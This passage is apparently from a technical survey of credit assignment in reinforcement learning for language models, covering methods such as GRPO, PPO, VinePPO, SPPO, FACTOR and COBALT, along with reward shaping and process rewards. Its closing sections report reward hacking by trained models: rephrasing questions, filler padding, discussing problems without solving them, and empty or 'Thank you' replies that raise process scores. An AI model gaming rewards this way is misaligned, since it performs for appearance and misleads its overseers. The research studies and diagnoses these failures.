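In a larger experiment, the researchers took a checkpoint of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 after 19.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it with RLP on 250 million tokens. The baseline was the same model after another 200 billion tokens of next-token training, which takes far more compute. Before post-training, the RLP model scored 61.3 and the baseline 42.8, but the baseline's low score probably reflects trouble with the question format. After identical post-training, the scores were 68.1 and 65.3. This is the best evidence that RLP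 can be worth the compute it uses, although it comes from one model and the baseline did better on one of the two science averages.

| Method | Starting model | Training text | Rollouts per position | Compute matched with next-token training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | Distilled reasoning model, 14B | Competition mathematics | 8 | No |
| RLP | Base models, 1.7B to 14B | Pretraining mixtures and reasoning data | 16 | Yes, in one test |
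| BOW | Instruction-tuned models, 7B and 8B | Mystery stories | 5 | No |
| Next-segment rewards | Base models after instruction tuning, 3B to 8B | Web text, plus mathematics questions | 8 | No |
| Next-sequence rewards | Pretrained fast-weight models, 0.76B and 1.3B | Long documents | Five-token continuations from eight positions per text | No |

Despite names such as "Reinforcement Pre-Training", all of these runs start from a model that has already had some ordinary pretraining. The earliest checkpoint used was a Nemotron model trained on 4 trillion tokens, a fifth of its full pretraining. A billion tokens of RLP raised its average score from 12.1 to 24.1, but the experiment didn't compare this with further next-token training from the same checkpoint. Starting from random parameters would be much harder, because an untrained model can't write a thought that helps it predict anything and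 would learn almost nothing from a 0/1 reward.

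## Dividing one final reward among tokens and turns

In mathematics and coding, a finished answer is often easy to check, but the work leading up to it is hard to judge. The model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single outcome reward, pass or fail, which the training method must turn into an update for every token. The simplest methods give every token the same credit. Others use extra computation to estimate which parts of a response changed its chance of success.

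### Sequence-level training for translation

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used outcome rewards to train small networks on German–English subtitles. After finishing each translation, the network received a single reward, the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the translation shares with a human reference.

"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient rule. Starting from random parameters, REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time, because a network choosing at random among 10,000 or more words almost never writes a sentence worth rewarding. The paper's method, MIXER, therefore begins with ordinary cross-entropy training. It then applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps cross-entropy for the rest, moving the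 boundary earlier in stages until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence.

In translation, MIXER raised the BLEU score from 17.74 to 20.73. Scheduled sampling reached 20.12, so most of the gain was available without a reward for the whole sentence. The reward mattered more in summarising news stories, where MIXER raised ROUGE, a similar overlap score, from 13.01 to 16.22, while scheduled sampling lowered it to 12.18. But the gain was specific to the metric. The summariser trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the network trained on cross-entropy alone.

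Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard response-level bandit, later followed the same order, with a reward model in place of BLEU. Responses have since grown from around 500 tokens in early work on human feedback to an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 problems, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment.

### When the two descriptions give the same update

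The response-level bandit and the token-level decision process are equivalent when there is a single final reward, even for responses this long. Jang derives this for training without a baseline. Let S_t be the direction that makes token t more likely, and r_k the reward that arrives at token k. For one sampled response, the two updates are

$$\hat g_{\text{bandit}}=\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat g_{\text{token}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{k\ge t} r_k\Big)S_t$$

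If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, every token's return-to-go equals the total reward, so the two updates are identical for every sampled response, not just on average.

The bandit and token-level updates differ when some rewards arrive before the end. Suppose three tokens bring rewards of 1, 0 and 1. The bandit update weights the tokens 2, 2 and 2, while the token-level update weights them 2, 1 and 1. The extra weight on the second and third tokens averages out over many samples, as past rewards do in on-policy distillation, but until then it adds noise. Jang wrote the note to correct his earlier statement in a podcast that the multi-step version has higher variance.

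He meant a different effect, which depends on the length of the response and applies to both versions. The variance of a sum of T terms is made up of T variances and the covariances of T(T − 1)/2 pairs of terms, or 499,500 pairs for a response of 1,000 tokens. In the worst case, the variance therefore grows with the square of the length. This is a worst case because the directions S_t for different tokens are uncorrelated on their own, and any covariance comes from the reward they share.

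Jang explains that laboratories reward whole responses because they have no good way to score single tokens. Whether a solution is valid or a program passes its tests depends on the finished text. In practice, training also uses a baseline, and the bandit and token-level descriptions then lead to different methods, because a bandit has one baseline per prompt while a token-level method can have a different one at every position.

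### Learned values and group averages

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, learns a baseline for every position by training a second network, the value network, to predict the return-to-go from any partial response. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's predictions and the returns that follow. The value network is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model that outputs one number instead of token probabilities. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the value network and its optimizer take up 112 GB of memory (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024, *VinePPO*).

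PPO computes the advantage of a token from changes in the predicted value V:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\qquad\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a token's advantage depends on the changes after it. The table applies the formula to the response "Ice forms when cooled", which earns a reward of 1, with γ = 1 and a value network that makes no errors.

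| Token | Value before | Value after | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forms | 0.68 | 0.5 | −0.18 | +0.32 |
| when | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| cooled | 0.5 | 1 (the reward) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

At λ = 0, "forms" gets its true advantage of −0.18, but only because the values are correct. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final result minus the value before the token. With this setting, errors in the value network don't bias the average update, but "forms" gets credit for an ending that happened to go well. Since values lie between 0 and 1, no token in a successful response can have a negative advantage at λ = 1, even if it was a mistake that the model later repaired.

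PPO also limits the size of each update. It reuses a batch of responses for several updates and tracks how much each token's probability has changed since the model generated it. With the common limit of 20%, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the updates once its probability is 20% above its original value.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps this limit but drops the value network. The model writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful response therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and the others each have −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

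GRPO copies each response's number to every token in that response. A detour in the successful response gets +1.73, and a correct first half in a failed response gets −0.58. Over many groups these errors tend to cancel, because steps that help are more common in successful responses. Despite the errors, GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

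Dropping the value network means generating more responses. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing responses with one another. If all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

### Restarting from a partial solution

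Kazemnejad and colleagues suspected that PPO's weakness was the quality of its value network, not the idea of assigning credit more finely. Text offers an unusual way around this problem, because generation can restart from any earlier point if the model is given the partial response again. Their method, VinePPO, does this at the start of each reasoning step. The model generates nine continuations from that point, and the fraction that reach the right answer is the value estimate. VinePPO doesn't train on these continuations.

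Suppose a solution has three steps. The model has a 0.5 chance of success before it starts, 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the second, and its final answer is wrong. The credit for each step is the change in the chance of success:

| Step | Chance before | Chance or result after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The credits add up to −0.5, the total change from start to finish. GRPO would have given all three steps the same negative advantage, while VinePPO reinforces the good first step and assigns most of the negative credit to the second. The total isn't evidence that the credits are right, because the middle values cancel and any numbers in place of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the same sum.

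The estimates are also noisy. With nine continuations at each point, the credit of +0.3 has a standard error of about 0.21. The errors average out over many responses. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they increased the number of continuations from one to three to nine.

They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but compares each response with the average of the others. The gap was wider on MATH, the harder dataset. Each training round took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster on the small model and 1.51 times faster on the large one, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer updates.

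To see what had gone wrong in PPO, they estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations. They then checked whether the value network gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, it did barely better than random guessing. Yet the same networks looked well trained by the usual measure of fit, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. A network can score that well by learning which problems are easy, even if it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution. The value network's errors also grew toward the end of solutions, perhaps because later steps vary more and resemble the training data less.

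### The case for one advantage per response

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, agree that PPO's value network is poor but propose a different remedy. They found that its predictions over long reasoning responses separated correct responses from incorrect ones only near the end. Some of this is expected, since the outcome becomes more predictable as the answer approaches, but a good value network's prediction would also fall at the step where a solution goes wrong.

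SPPO explicitly treats the whole response as a single bandit action. A value model reads only the prompt and predicts the chance that the language model will solve it. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction, and every token receives it. If the prediction is 0.25, a correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and an incorrect one has −0.25. GRPO gets the same values in the earlier example before dividing by the standard deviation, but SPPO needs only one response per prompt to compute them.

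They trained two models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Baseline | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | Predicted at every token | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | Group average | 47.08 | 57.44 |
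| SPPO | Predicted from the prompt | 48.06 | 58.11 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is one point or less, and two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the two methods seem about equally good. The stronger result is speed, as Wang and colleagues report that SPPO matched GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster because it doesn't have to generate eight responses to every prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter value model also worked for the 7-billion-parameter language model, with an average score of 58.56, which suggests that predicting whether a model can solve a problem is much easier than solving it.

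Wang and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that treating the response as one action makes the variance independent of its length and solves the credit-assignment problem. The advantage is a single number whatever the length, but the update still adds up one term per token, as Jang's analysis shows. A method that gives every step the same credit does not solve credit assignment, even if it performs well.

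The experiment also hardly tests whether accurate step-by-step credit is useful, because the PPO runs used λ = 1, a setting that gives no negative credit to bad steps within a successful response. VinePPO does test this, but on shorter solutions, and the SPPO experiments don't include it. For long responses, the choice between VinePPO and SPPO may depend on compute. If a 23,000-token response has 20 steps, generating nine continuations from the start of each step is equivalent to generating roughly 90 more full responses, or about two million tokens.

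In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how many of these techniques are necessary. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on a single mathematics problem, with one response per round and the raw 0/1 reward as the training signal. Within about 200 rounds, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from solving its training problem about 10% of the time to solving it every time. Its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to 40%. The model can't have learned that much mathematics from one problem, so the training probably brought out abilities it already had. An OLMo model learned its training problem but did not improve on others.

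Replacing the raw reward with a GRPO-style advantage made little difference, unless the model solved the training problem less than 5% of the time. In those cases, the advantage made test accuracy less likely to collapse. Hu and colleagues conclude that the design of the advantage matters less than earlier papers claim.

Another of their results shows that a baseline can matter a great deal, even if the usual choices are about equally good on problems of moderate difficulty. Training diverged when they gave 0 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. Subtracting 1 from the original rewards of 1 and 0 leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, so the difference must come from the noise in single updates and how it builds up. With the original rewards, the model learns only from correct responses, which are definite examples of what to do, whereas with the shifted rewards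 it learns only from incorrect ones, and lowering the probability of one wrong answer doesn't identify which other answer should become more likely.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, try a middle position. They treat several consecutive tokens as one action, since a decision such as defining a variable usually takes more than one token. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 84.1% of the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 80.5% for PPO and 81.1% for GRPO. But the method changes only the probability ratio that PPO uses to limit its updates, not how training assigns credit. It mixes in the ratios of the next few tokens, and in the best setting the current token still has about four fifths of the weight. The gain is therefore better evidence that smoother updates help than that larger actions do.

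### How much one result can teach

All these methods start from very little information. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a pass/fail result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit. At a 10% pass rate it is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is only about 0.08. The result can't carry more than 1 bit however long the response is, so for a response of 23,000 tokens there is less than 0.00005 bits per token. In next-token prediction, by contrast, a correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.2 carries 2.3 bits by itself, though that information is about what someone wrote and not about whether it was right.

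At low pass rates, most of the information comes from the rare successes. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure about 0.015. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reflects this. Wang and colleagues work out the advantages for pass/fail rewards, where p is the share of the group that succeeded:

$$A_{\text{success}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

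When half the responses in a group succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. When one in eight succeeds, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. But the model has to produce a success first. At a 1% pass rate, a group of eight rarely contains one, while at a 50% pass rate more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. Choosing problems of moderate difficulty can therefore help more than refining how a method divides the reward.

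No formula can extract more than 1 bit from a pass/fail result, so a method that judges individual steps must get its information elsewhere. VinePPO generates more responses, each with its own result. A value network uses the results of earlier responses to similar prompts, which takes less compute but works only if the network generalises well. A third option is to collect rewards that contain new information about the steps themselves.

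### Credit across many turns

A model that uses tools or acts in a simulated environment faces a harder version of the problem. In the tasks Zhang surveys, an attempt takes between 10 and more than 100 turns, each made up of a model response and an observation from the environment. In one software-engineering set-up, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, with success or failure known only at the end. If the model makes a fatal mistake on turn 3, GRPO penalises the dozens of sensible turns that follow as much as the mistake itself.

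Restarting is also harder than in mathematics, where a solution is entirely text and feeding it back restores nearly everything that matters. A web page or a file system has its own state, which the text of the conversation may record only partly. Zhang proves that without restoring this hidden state, or making further assumptions about it, the recorded text, actions and results may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

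GiGPO, a 2025 method, avoids restarts by looking for states that several attempts reached. For example, four attempts at a shopping task might reach the same results page. If the two that then open the first product succeed and the two that search again fail, GiGPO gives opening the product more credit at that point. It combines this comparison with GRPO's comparison of whole attempts. GiGPO needs no value network or extra generation, but it can compare individual actions this way only where states repeat.

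Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, return to learned values and use two kinds. One predicts the return before each turn, the other before each token. The turn's advantage sets the overall level of credit, and the token advantages only move credit around within the turn:

$$A_{k,j}=A^{\text{turn}}_k+\alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j}-\bar A^{\text{tok}}_k\big)$$

Here k indexes the turn, j indexes the token and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.4 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, which average 0.1. With α = 1, the tokens get 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which still average to the turn's advantage of 0.4.

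With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA succeeded on 95.5% of tasks in ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), 76.0% in WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 52.2% in ScienceWorld (a text simulation of science experiments). It beat all the baselines, including GRPO, GiGPO and PPO, on overall success in each. Its value network kept only two of the original model's 28 layers, which cut value-estimation time by about 90% and worked better than the full network. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of the same trained models, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

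*How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about which level of credit matters. Its method, FACTOR, restores two intermediate states from each attempt and runs four short continuations from each state. It uses the results to train a value network, and each action's credit is the change in value, as in VinePPO. A copy of the model, given what happened after the action, then divides this credit among the action's tokens.

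A loss that averages over all tokens gives longer actions more weight. A six-token action with a credit of 0.6 contributes 3.6 to such a loss, while a three-token action with a credit of 1.0 contributes only 3.0. FACTOR also corrects this by averaging within each action first.

The table compares the full method with a baseline that uses one advantage for the whole attempt, and with versions of FACTOR that lack one of the two levels. The figures are differences in success rate, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model:

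| Comparison | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR against the baseline | +2.2 | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| Effect of removing credit for each action | −2.1 | −1.9 | −3.5 |
| Effect of removing the division among tokens | +0.2 | −1.6 | −2.1 |

Deciding which action deserves credit mattered on all three tasks, while dividing that credit among tokens helped on two and made almost no difference on the third. FACTOR beat the baseline in all nine comparisons (three environments with three training runs each), which makes this result more reliable than most in this area. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the baseline, but only 1.25 times as much training time. Given the same total computing time, the baseline still scored 1.6 points lower on ALFWorld and 1.8 points lower on WebShop. The method requires an environment that can be restored to an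 earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a live website.

### Treating each turn as its own problem

Some tasks allow training without assigning credit across turns. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies programming tasks in which the model writes a program, sees one failed test and tries again. A reference model first makes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to three turns in each. COBALT keeps the attempts that contain at least one correct program, discards the easiest of these and splits the rest at every turn. In training, the model reads a problem with some earlier programs and their feedback, and writes only the next program. Its reward is the share of hidden tests that this program passes.

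This turns one multi-turn task into several response-level bandits. The horizon ends with the current program, so the model gets no credit for a program that fails but produces useful feedback. But training doesn't have to generate turns one after another, and every turn has its own reward.

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, COBALT raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 22.7% to 31.7%, and of Qwen3-8B from 32.3% to 38.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts had already brought them to 27.7% and 34.7%, so practice at repairing programs accounts for about four points of each gain. The models kept improving up to the eighth turn, although they had trained on at most three. After three revisions, Qwen3-8B scored 34.9% with COBALT, compared with 30.5% and 33.1% with two methods that train on complete multi-turn attempts.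 The figures for those two methods come from another paper that used different training data, and Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison is not controlled.

They justify the approach with a condition called one-step recoverability, where a "step" is a whole turn. It requires that no action has an advantage below −1 under the best possible policy. With a reward between 0 and 1 at every turn, this means that a mistake lowers the total reward by at most one turn's reward. Programming meets the condition because each new program replaces the last one. An ideal programmer could write a correct program on the next turn whatever came before, so a bad program lowers the reward only for its own turn.

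When the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, every task meets the −1 limit, because no action can lower the reward by more than 1. This includes tasks where a single mistake makes success impossible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player has to push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. COBALT relies on a stronger property, that the current action doesn't affect the best result available on later turns. It also needs a reward at every turn.

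Chen and colleagues also prove that, with T turns, the best single-turn policy falls short of the best multi-turn policy by at most an amount proportional to T√η, where η limits the model's KL divergence from the reference model. The bound holds because a model that stays close to the reference model has little effect on which situations come up later. The theorem doesn't use recoverability. Because the bound grows with T and η, it gives little assurance for long tasks or for a model that has changed a lot in training.

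Real models are not ideal programmers, so recoverability also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues grouped problems by how many of the reference model's 16 attempts included a correct program, and compared Qwen3-8B after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same model after COBALT:

| Attempts with a correct program | Before COBALT | After COBALT |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
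| 25–50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 50–75% | 52.2 | 68.5 |
| Over 75% | 87.4 | 92.6 |

The gain was largest where the model could sometimes recover, and small where it almost never could. Misleading feedback or a basic misunderstanding of the problem can leave a model unable to repair its program in one turn, even though it is free to start again. In other tasks, an agent can make a mistake that it can't undo on the next turn, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message to the wrong person. A method that scores each turn separately would not teach the agent to avoid the harm that follows, so these tasks need a horizon that extends across turns.

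## Adding rewards before the final answer

A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, however a method divides it among steps. A process reward can add information if something examines the step itself, such as a person who reads it or a program that runs it. But an added reward can also change which responses score best, and several training runs have failed for that reason.

### Redistribution and new information

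Chan and colleagues redistribute the reward for a finished response across its tokens. Their reward model scores only finished responses, but it is a transformer, so it also computes attention weights that show how heavily each token counted toward the score. Their method gives each token a share of the score in proportion to its weight. If a response scores 2 and a token has 10% of the attention, that token receives 0.2. This adds almost no computation, and they report faster and more stable training. But the weights don't show whether a token raised or lowered the score, so a harmful token in a response with a positive score still receives a positive reward.

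Checking the step "17 × 24 = 418" with a calculator halfway through a solution adds new information, because it shows that the step is wrong (the product is 408) whether or not the final answer is correct.

Learned methods can fall between these cases. *DeltaTTG* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the overall credit for an attempt fixed but uses other attempts to learn how to split it. The researchers train a language model as a "progress meter" on recorded attempts by many agents. Given the history so far, the meter predicts whether the attempt will succeed and how many tokens the agent still has to write.

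Suppose a successful attempt has three steps of equal length, and the estimated remaining work goes from 900 tokens to 500, up to 600, and then to 0. Ye and colleagues divide a fifth of the credit equally and the rest in proportion to the reductions of 400, 0 and 600. If GRPO would have given every step an advantage of 1, the steps now get 1.16, 0.2 and 1.64, which still average to 1. On three sets of agent tasks, the method raised the average score from 67.1 with GRPO to 72.9 for Qwen3-4B, and from 59.3 to 66.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But it never changes the sign of the credit, so a helpful step in a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage, though a smaller one.

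### Sources of step feedback

Feedback on single steps can come from people, from software, or from a process-reward model, which is a network that learns to score steps. Each has a different main cost:

| Source | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Whether a step is correct and sensible | Skilled labour for every step |
| Tests and tools | Whether a step passes a formal check | Little per check, but many steps have no such check |
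| Process-reward model | The label a step would probably get | Labels for training, and errors that the policy can exploit |
| Progress estimates | How much a step changes the chance of success | Many continuations from each step |

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that progress estimates generally can't be used in robotics because they require restarting from each step. A less demanding option is to have a general-purpose language model judge the steps without further training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gets finer scores from such a judge by using the probabilities it assigns to all possible scores, and reports that the resulting step rewards made reinforcement learning more efficient in robotics and mathematics.

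### Human step labels for choosing answers

The best-known study of human step labels is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions to MATH problems with one step per line. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model on the labels up to the first mistake. The training set contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about eleven labels per solution. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, since it must have scored at least one step wrongly.

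The process-reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct. It scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities, so three steps at 0.9 gave 0.73. For each of 500 held-out problems, it scored up to 1,860 generated solutions, and the highest-scoring one was correct for 78.2% of problems. An outcome-reward model, trained only on whether whole solutions reached the right answer, did slightly better than a majority vote and clearly worse than the process-reward model. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process-reward model was right on 72.9% of questions, the outcome-reward model on 63.8%, and a majority vote on 61.3%.

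This comparison is uneven because the two reward models learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process-reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the kind of label. The models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size, even when the outcome labels came from the large model and could mark a solution wrong for reaching the right answer by wrong reasoning.

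The study compared ways to train a judge. It did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so it doesn't show that step rewards produce a better policy. Choosing among existing solutions is also easier for a judge than providing rewards during reinforcement learning, because the policy then keeps changing to raise the judge's score, including by producing text that the judge overrates.

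### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the following reward for each move from state s to state s′:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

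Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards collapses, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If finished responses have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every response to a given prompt loses the same amount of reward, so the best response doesn't change.

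In the ice example, one can use the value of each state as its potential, with γ = 1. "Ice" has a potential of 0.68, "Ice melts" 0.8 and "Ice forms" 0.5, and adding "when" changes nothing. The rewards, including the final 0 or 1, are then:

| Sentence | First choice | "when" | Last word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice melts when heated | +0.12 | 0 | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 0.32 |
| Ice forms when cooled | −0.18 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0.32 |
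| Ice forms when heated | −0.18 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.68 |

The two true sentences still tie, and the false one is still exactly 1 below them. Without discounting, an agent also can't gain extra reward by going round in a circle, because it loses any added potential by the time it returns to its starting point. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of added rewards to rewards that are not differences of potentials. They also prove that any such reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

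The condition on finished responses is easy to overlook. If Φ for a finished response is a judge's score, that score becomes part of the total and can change which response has the highest total. Chan and colleagues' attention method avoids this because the shares for each response add up to its original reward. Adding them to that reward doubles every total, so the responses stay in the same order.

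The theorem guarantees that the added reward is harmless, but not that it is useful. With γ = 1, the return-to-go after shaping is G_t − Φ(s_t), so the potential acts only as a baseline in a policy-gradient update. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for learners that store an estimated return for each action. Adding the potential-based reward has the same effect on their updates as starting them with different estimates. Shaping can matter more to a method with a short horizon. In the table, "Melts" immediately earns +0.12, its true advantage, so even a learner with a horizon of zero would favour it.

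### Rewarding progress

A change in the chance of success is a difference of potentials, which makes it a natural process reward. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, asked whose chance of success it should measure. In their method, the weight on a step a in state s is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here Q^π is the chance of a correct answer if π, the policy in training, continues after the step. A^μ is the step's progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success for another policy μ, the "prover". The setting α controls the strength of the progress reward.

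Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing. Progress is then Q^π minus the value of the state, and the value is only a baseline, so the average update is the outcome-only update multiplied by 1 + α. A very strong prover is no more useful. It succeeds whether or not the step was good, so the progress measured under it is close to zero everywhere.

A moderately stronger prover can magnify the difference a step makes to the chance of success. One way to build a stronger prover is to sample K solutions from the policy and count success if any of them is right, which raises a success rate of p to 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so its progress is 0.25 instead of 0.1. With K = 32, the chance rises only from 0.966 to 0.999, so the progress is 0.03.

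The formula gives each step only its own progress, so the progress term has a horizon of zero, even though the prover's continuations run to the end of the solution. If the formula also added the progress of later steps, the sum would reduce to the final result minus a baseline, as in the shaping theorem, and the prover would contribute nothing on average. Excluding later progress lets the term add information, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. A step can earn credit because the prover could finish from it, even if the policy can't. Setlur and colleagues' analysis therefore requires that the prover's ranking of steps not conflict too strongly with the policy's.

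They trained a network to predict progress and used it in reinforcement learning on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics problems was more than 7% higher than with an outcome-reward model alone, and training reached a given accuracy about six times faster. That speed-up doesn't account for generating the continuations needed to train the network. The best prover for both models was the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model, which soon became weaker than the policies it was helping to train.

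They also tried rewarding each step with the strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The resulting policies learned only to rephrase the question. If a strong prover succeeds 95% of the time from the original question, it will succeed about as often after a restatement, so each restatement gets a reward of about 0.95, compared with about zero under a progress reward.

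### Paying for padding

The same problem arises whenever training adds up positive step scores. Suppose a process-reward model gives 0.6 to a harmless filler step, such as "Let us think about this carefully", and 0.9 to a sound step:

| Response | Sum | Average | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten filler steps at 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Three sound steps at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on the sum favours the filler by more than two to one. The average ranks these two responses correctly, but a model can exploit it by adding easy steps. A response with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.63. Adding five easy steps at 0.9 raises the average to 0.8, even though the mistake remains and the lowest score is still 0.1.

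Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method called PURE on the weakest step. If step w has the lowest score in a response of n steps, the return for step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&\text{if }t\le w\\0&\text{if }t>w\end{cases}$$

Each step up to and including the weakest one gets the weakest step's score, because those steps led to it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores.

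With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the language model averaged about 30 on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. The process-reward model gave positive scores to opening steps that discussed the problem and negative scores to wrong attempts at solving it. Summing the scores amplified this difference, and the language model learned to discuss problems without solving them. With weakest-step scoring, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

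The summed process reward alone could hide padding, but a developer can spot it by also plotting the average step score, the number of steps, and accuracy on problems with known answers. If a model moved from the three sound steps to the ten filler ones, the summed reward would rise from 2.7 to 6.0, but the average step score would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, the number of steps would more than triple, and accuracy would drop. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also warns that step feedback can produce needlessly long reasoning unless something constrains the response as a whole.

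Padding also shows up in how many responses reach the length limit and how repetitive they are, both of which Cheng and colleagues tracked. In a run that combined answer checking with doubled process rewards, long and repetitive responses that still passed the answer check first appeared at step 361. Training collapsed at step 365, so a developer who checked the curves only every 50 steps would have missed the warning.

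Weakest-step scoring doesn't prevent every exploit. When Cheng and colleagues used process rewards alone, every run eventually failed, in one case at training step 270. The process reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, because a response with no real steps has no bad step to lower its score. With this exploit, response length would fall instead of rising.

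### Process rewards in reinforcement learning

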